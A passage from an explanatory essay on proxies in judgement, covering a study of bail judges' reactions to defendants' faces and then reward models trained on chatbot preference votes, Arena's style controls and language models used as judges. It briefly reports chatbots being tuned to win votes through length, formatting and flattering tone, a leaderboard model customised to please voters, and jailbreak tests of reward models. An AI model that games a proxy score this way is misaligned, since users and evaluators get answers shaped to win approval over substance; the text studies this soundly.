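of the improvement over guessing. Measured by the share of variation explained, the photograph reached 0.03 and the combined model 0.11, so the face accounts for about 27 percent of what the model could predict. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore describe the face as explaining between a quarter and nearly a half of the predictable variation.

The photograph explains only about 3 percent of all the variation in judges' decisions. Neither this share nor the earlier one measures what the photograph adds to the file, because a face also reveals things that the file records, such as sex. Judges detained men 10.2 percentage points more often than women, and the photograph model's predictions differed by sex by about the same amount.

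The low total also doesn't show that the model is poor. A judge either detains a defendant or doesn't, so even a model that predicted every defendant's exact chance of detention would leave much of the variation unexplained. The agreement ceiling is unknown because a defendant normally gets only one such decision per arrest, so there are no repeat decisions from which to measure the noise.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether what people already knew about faces could fully explain the network's predictions. People rated the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Others were paid to guess which of two defendants of the same sex, race and approximate age a judge had detained, and they were right only 51.4 percent of the time. These ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions.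 After controlling for all of them, the predictions were almost as strongly related to judges' decisions as before.

The facial features the network detected might still have been a real sign of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated how strongly judges responded to the risk of a new arrest, and calculated how much riskier defendants with unfavourable faces would have to be to justify the judges' treatment of them. Among released defendants, the actual difference in risk was only about half that large. For the overall difference to be large enough, the link between face and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among detained defendants as among released ones. No one can check this, because of selective labels: we can't observe whether detained defendants would have been rearrested if released. But a gap that large seems implausible, and Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude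 that the judges' response to faces was mostly an error.

### Naming what the network found

A neural network's weights apply to pixels, so researchers can't interpret them as they would the weights of a regression. Earlier studies had linked judges' decisions to the weather, the cases they had just heard and whether their football team had lost, but in each study a researcher had to think of the variable first. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted a way to find features of faces that nobody had thought of.

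A common technique highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. On a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the entire face, since age shows nearly everywhere. It also couldn't show how those pixels would have to change to make someone look older.

Changing the pixels directly doesn't work either, because most combinations of pixels don't look like a face. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a second system, a generative adversarial network, to produce realistic mug shots. One part generates images, another learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. The trained generator turns a list of numbers into a face, and a small change to the numbers produces a similar face.

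They could then start with one artificial face and adjust its numbers in whichever direction most raised the predicted chance of detention, a process they call morphing. The original and morphed faces differ only in ways that affect the prediction, whereas two real defendants would also differ in many irrelevant ways. When they morphed faces to raise the predicted age instead, the faces looked convincingly older.

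The researchers might have seen whatever they expected to see in the pairs, so they asked online participants to interpret them instead. The participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of detention and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy began slightly above 50 percent and rose to nearly 70 percent. They then described the difference in their own words, and many said that the faces with a lower chance of detention looked tidier, or "well-groomed".

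Other participants rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the procedure with morphs that held grooming constant. This time participants noticed that the faces with a lower chance of detention were wider, rounder or puffier, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call "heavy-faced".

Both features also predicted the decisions of real judges after allowing for demographics and the facial features that psychologists had already studied. The table compares the differences in detention rates, in percentage points. The overall detention rate was 23.3 percent.

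| Comparison | Difference in detention rate |
|---|---|
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 |
| Violent and non-violent charges | 4.8 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Highest and lowest quarters of the network's predictions | 20.4 |

Comparing the top and bottom quarters makes the facial features look somewhat more important than the charge. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, those quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, while violent and non-violent charges are about 2.1 apart. Per standard deviation, the differences are about 2.2 points for grooming, 2.8 for a heavy face and 2.3 for a violent charge. Looking tidy still matters about as much as whether the charge is violent, which is remarkable.

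Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who work with these courts, hadn't recognised the pattern, so interviewing people with experience of bail hearings might never have revealed it. But the procedure can find only features that the generator can vary and participants can describe, and judges might respond to something in a face that nobody has a name for.

### From a correlation to a cause

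Every step of this procedure could succeed with a feature that is only a proxy for what judges respond to. The network could use grooming to predict decisions, participants could notice it in the morphs, and it could correlate with judges' decisions, even if no judge paid attention to it. For instance, an untidy defendant may have been arrested during a fight, and the judge may be responding to the police officer's account of it. The network would not have that account, so the procedure would wrongly attribute its effect to the defendant's appearance in the photograph.

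Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether the two features were simply proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty, and they didn't appear to be. But the researchers couldn't check everything that judges heard in court.

They also ran an experiment in which participants acted as judges and decided whether to detain defendants after seeing the current charge, past arrests and a mug shot. The researchers randomly morphed each mug shot to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Participants detained defendants with worse records more often, which suggests that they took the task seriously. They also detained the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often, although appearance was unrelated to the records.

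Random assignment rules out the fight and any other hidden difference between the defendants as explanations, so the morphs themselves must have affected the participants' decisions. But a morph may change more than the feature it is named for. A rounder face might also look younger or friendlier, and participants could have been responding to that.

Ludwig and Mullainathan still leave open whether these features affect real judges' decisions. The participants weren't judges, their choices sent nobody to jail, and they saw little besides a short record and a photograph. A judge who has handled thousands of cases might have learned to ignore appearances, or might give them less weight after hearing from the lawyers. In Mecklenburg County, grooming and face shape varied along with everything else about the defendants, so the court data can't isolate their effect.

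## People choosing between chatbot answers

When people compare chatbot answers, nearly all the text they read is on record, and the missing information is mostly about the people themselves. A bail judge, by contrast, learns things in court that are not in the file.

Someone reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. A reward model is a stand-in trained on many such choices. It is usually a fine-tuned language model that gives each answer a score, r, and fitting it means minimising

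−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The reward model is a Bradley–Terry model that computes its scores from the text. AI companies use it to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. A proxy can do more harm here than in essay scoring, because training keeps pushing the chatbot toward whatever raises the score.

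Reward models can match people's votes very closely in aggregate. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site began ranking new chatbots on July 30, 2026 with a reward model trained on millions of these votes. To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank chatbots released later. The rank correlation with the scores from live votes was above 0.98. A ranking averages over many votes, so the reward model can get many individual votes wrong and still put the chatbots in the right order.

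A reward model's inputs are usually only the prompt and the answers, with no record of who made the choice, why they needed the answer, or which instructions they were following. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, raters picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A polite refusal to explain how to pick a lock might be chosen as the less harmful answer but rejected when raters were picking the more helpful one. A reward model trained on the combined data cannot determine which instruction applied.

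### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of hidden information "hidden context" and analyse how it affects a reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer to read about something else.

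The table adds some invented values for each answer.

| Users | Share | Answer that mentions the grant | Answer that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Mentioning the grant does more good on average, but 80 percent of users choose the answer that leaves it out. Each choice counts equally, whether the user has a mild preference or a desperate need, so the reward model scores the more popular answer log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher. Training then teaches the chatbot to stop mentioning the grant.

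Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove more generally that when hidden context affects people's choices, a standard preference model ranks answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers.

The main step of the proof is short. When the loss is at its minimum, changing any answer's score slightly makes no difference to it. This happens when, for each answer a, the model's predictions add up to the observed choices:

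Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ P(a over b)

Both sums run over the other answers, b. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, and the right side is proportional to the Borda count, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and each answer gets a separate score. Real reward models have to generalise from one answer to another, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

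Ranking by Borda count can give a different result from following the majority. In a second invented example, 60 percent of users want one thing and 40 percent want another.

| Answer | Value to 60% of users | Value to 40% of users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

In one example with three answers, A, B and C, most users prefer A to B and A is better on average. B still gets the highest score, because everyone prefers B to C, while 40 percent of users prefer C to A. Without C in the data, A would have come first. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers people compared them with.

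More choices of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Suppose the lower-income students in the first example valued the grant answer at 1 instead of 10. They would still choose it, so the votes would not change, but its average value would fall to 3.4, and the answer without the grant would now have the higher average. Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

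Ratings would contain the missing information about how strong people's preferences are, since a regression on ratings tends towards the average. It would then matter whether people use the scale in the same way. Ratings also give more influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan et al. warn could be dangerous.

They also show that the scores still rank answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because the grant matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

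### Predicting a distribution of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, begins by detecting where hidden context matters. The model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In the simpler version, each answer a gets an average μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and the predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that wins easily in some comparisons and loses badly in similar ones gets a large standard deviation. The share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for is then

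r² = var(μ) / [var(μ) + average of σ²]

On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method had detected that the data combined conflicting instructions, although nobody had labelled which instructions each choice followed.

A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to make the reward model more cautious, scoring each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution instead of the average. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. For each prompt, they checked whether a harmful answer scored higher than a safe one.

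| Reward model | Choices it learned from | Harmful answer scores higher | Correctly picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of scores helped only when combined with a cautious score, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other, such as a helpful reply to a harmful request.

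A wide distribution indicates that something is missing from the inputs, but not what. The spread may reflect different instructions, different people or one person's inconsistency. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the same person judged both answers. Because choices contain so little information about strength of preference, the shape of each distribution depends partly on the researchers' assumptions.

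Later work has tried to separate the qualities that a single score blends together. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) study training in repeated rounds, where a chatbot learns from automatic judgements of its own answers. They argue that each round strengthens whichever quality dominates the scores. They use GPT-4o to estimate which qualities, such as conciseness or vividness, led people to each choice. A second model predicts which qualities matter for each new prompt. They adjust these predictions to keep the overall mix of qualities the same as in the original choices, then give the chatbot the resulting qualities as instructions.

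This reduced the drift towards a few dominant qualities and improved results on standard tests. But the mix of qualities it preserves comes from GPT-4o's guesses about why people chose as they did, and those guesses could be systematically biased.

### From pairs of answers to plain descriptions

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tried to describe what people chose without deciding in advance what to look for. They analysed seven datasets of choices, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

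They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents this difference using 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. The network learns the features as it is trained to reconstruct the original difference from them, without using people's choices.

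Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs of answers in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

The last step brings in the choices. For each feature z, a logistic regression estimates

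P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count. Including length prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it makes answers longer. The table shows some of the results, as the change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature and length stays the same.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
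| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

The preferences conflict across datasets. Arena's voters tended to reject refusals even when the other answer was unsafe, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that refused harmful requests to answers that complied. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. When a developer combines these datasets, the source of each choice becomes another piece of hidden context.

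Movva and colleagues used all the features together to predict people's choices, and measured accuracy by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, a black box that read the full text. A few describable features therefore provide about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third may come from rarer features, or from combinations that a weighted sum misses.

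In part of the Community Alignment data, people explained their choices. When a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features, 60.4 percent matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33.3 percent matched at least one of four random inactive features.

This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, but weaker evidence that those differences drove their choices. The two answers barely differ on an inactive feature, so anyone who mentioned a real difference would be more likely to name an active one, whether or not it had influenced them. People may also be wrong about their own reasons, as the kidney studies showed.

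The method can also estimate how much people differ. In Community Alignment, people differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Giving each person a separate weight on this one feature improved the model's predictions of new choices, as rater-specific models did for comment moderation, but the AUC rose by only about 1 percent with up to 16 conversations per person.

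### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed ones. A preference for a feature is measurable if the two answers differ on that feature in some pairs. It is expressed if the feature also predicts which answer people choose.

No method can recover how much a person cares about a criterion from choices between answers that never differ on it. For example, if a person gives weight w to whether an answer reflects traditional values, and two answers differ by d on that feature, the feature contributes w × d to the choice. If d is zero in every pair, the contribution is always zero, so every value of w fits the choices equally well.

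How developers generate the answers therefore limits what they can learn from people. PRISM and Community Alignment both told people to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered. For Community Alignment, researchers asked a single model for four answers that reflected diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment. Someone who cared a lot about the environment could have shown this through their choices in Community Alignment but might have had little chance to in PRISM.

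Developers can check this before paying anyone to choose, because the first two steps of the method need only the answers.

### Correlates of a choice

Movva and colleagues say they "cannot be sure if these features causally affect human preference". The features correlate with people's choices, and a reward model can learn from a correlation whether or not it is causal.

The largest effect in their table shows why this matters. Community Alignment's raters strongly disfavoured answers that emphasised sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked, so the raters were apparently rejecting answers for being off topic. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75 percent of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned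 to treat sustainability as a proxy for irrelevance could penalise a good answer to a question about recycling.

The features describe only the answers, but relevance also depends on the prompt. Movva and colleagues tried including the prompt in the embeddings, but this didn't improve their predictions. The prompt may still matter to the raters, since in several earlier cases a large mistake about the criteria barely affected accuracy. Each regression also includes only length and one feature, so that feature's weight can reflect the effects of other features that tend to occur with it.

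Knowing the correlates of people's choices can still be useful. To make a reward model follow Arena's voters less faithfully, Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where voters had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. Training on the altered data raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions in a standard test from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent. Guessing would get 25 percent. Its accuracy on other questions hardly changed.

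### Length and formatting in a public ranking

Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score per chatbot. In August 2024 its creators tested how much those scores depended on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the model:

log odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃ + γ₄s₄

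Here β is a chatbot's score, each s is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight of that difference. The length difference is divided by the total length of both answers, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short.

Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. If two chatbots were otherwise equal, an answer longer by one standard deviation of this measure would win about 56 percent of the time. The weight on lists was 0.031, but it rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out. Answers with more lists are often longer, so without length in the model, the weight on lists included part of the effect of length.

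The table shows how the ranks of some chatbots of the time changed. Chatbots whose scores were too close to separate share a rank.

| Chatbot | No controls | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

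LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, so the last column may not rank chatbots by substance alone. Each chatbot has its own score, and the weight on length comes from comparing votes on the same chatbots when their answers were longer or shorter. But when a chatbot writes out its reasoning, its answer may be both longer and better. The weight on length would then include some of the benefit of reasoning, and controlling for length would remove credit the chatbot deserved.

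In April 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the controls. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Maverick version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Arena attributes the second result to some users having asked the chatbot to insult them. A model that included tone but not the request would have to average over people who wanted encouragement and people who wanted insults.

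Other variables concern the circumstances of the vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. A reward model that receives only text can't account for the effect of a slow response on the vote.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect which answer people choose. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds of a conversation than in the first, but the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. In votes collected during ordinary chats, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports a similar advantage for chatbots from the same company as the earlier answers, along with a preference for the answer on the left. In May 2026 Arena added a contextual variable for each effect so that neither would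 distort the ranking.

Position on the screen has nothing to do with an answer's quality, so removing its effect is easy to justify. The case is less clear for removing the advantage an answer gets when it comes from the same company as earlier answers. If an answer that continues smoothly from the previous one is more useful to the reader, controlling for this advantage removes something the reader values. That may be right for ranking chatbots in general, but it would be wrong for predicting what a particular user will choose.

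### Editing one feature at a time

Researchers can run experiments on a reward model that would be slow and expensive to run on people, such as altering one feature of thousands of answers and recording how the scores change. It is difficult to alter only that feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use a language model to rewrite the answers, for example to change their tone from negative to positive. They found that the language model often makes other changes, such as correcting typos.

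Suppose a reward model gives 2 extra points for correct spelling and ignores tone. A positive film review with typos scores 3. The language model rewrites it as a negative review and fixes the typos, so the new version scores 5. Comparing the two would suggest that a positive tone lowers the score by 2 points.

Reber and colleagues therefore have the language model rewrite the review a second time, back to positive. This version also has no typos and scores 5. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of tone, which is zero. The typo corrections cancel because both versions have them.

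The unwanted changes cancel exactly, on average, if they are the same in both directions and affect the score equally whatever the tone. Neither condition is certain. A language model may lengthen an answer when asked to make it more helpful and shorten it when asked to make it less helpful, and then the change in length wouldn't cancel. Researchers would also have to decide whether the extra detail was a side effect or part of being helpful. Still, in their experiments, comparing each answer with a single rewrite, or comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature, gave results that depended heavily on irrelevant differences.

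Edits can also be used as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method called Crome, in which a language model makes an answer worse in one respect that should matter, such as accuracy, while trying to leave the rest unchanged. The reward model learns to score the worsened answer lower and to ignore changes in features that shouldn't matter. The paper calls the edits approximations because a language model can't make them perfectly. Developers who use such a method impose criteria on the reward model instead of recovering them from people's choices.

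Another approach makes the reward model's weights easier to inspect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, many of which a language model can describe in words. Developers can change a feature's weight directly without affecting the scores of answers that lack the feature. But edits and weights both describe only the reward model, not the criteria of the people whose choices it was trained on.

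### Language models as judges

Developers also ask general-purpose language models to choose between answers, without training them on people's choices. The models' criteria may be quite different from people's. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that these judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. Arena says its reward model predicts votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

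Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied Movva and colleagues' method to the choices of both people and language models. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose one answer from each of 27,734 pairs that people had already compared. The models agreed with people about 70 percent of the time.

Fulfilling a harmful request lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 points more with Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people. All three models tended to choose answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that focused on flexibility and accepting uncertainty. People were also more likely than the models, by at least 7 points, to choose answers that framed a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy.

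These descriptions cover only part of what influenced the language models' choices. The features predicted those choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, while less interpretable methods reached 0.81 to 0.84. The features therefore achieved between a third and a half of the less interpretable methods' improvement over guessing.

Wedgwood and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1's choices with Reddit users' votes on legal and academic advice, and found agreement of only about 30 percent, whereas choosing at random would give 50 percent. Missing information, such as a comment's place in the thread, would normally push agreement towards 50 percent, not below it. GPT-5.1 may really tend to reject the answers Reddit users prefer. But Reddit users also appeared to favour automated replies that pointed to outside resources, which is surprising enough to justify checking whether the labels were reversed.

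A language model's stated score may also poorly reflect the information it has about an answer. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, studied this with news summaries instead of chatbot answers. They had two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 summaries on four criteria, and recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a score. They then fitted a simple model to predict experts' ratings from a few dozen features of that activity.

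The predictions usually agreed with the experts better than the stated scores did. For Gemma's judgements of coherence, agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but for consistency it fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Some of the gains may come from learning how the experts used the rating scale, because the simple model was trained on their ratings and the stated scores were produced without that training.

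The largest gain was for fluency, where Gemma's agreement went from −0.42 to 0.56. A negative figure means its stated scores disagreed with the experts more than random scores would have. Haldar and colleagues suspect the negative figure was partly due to their instructions, which asked for summaries with no formatting problems, when every summary in the collection was entirely in lower case.
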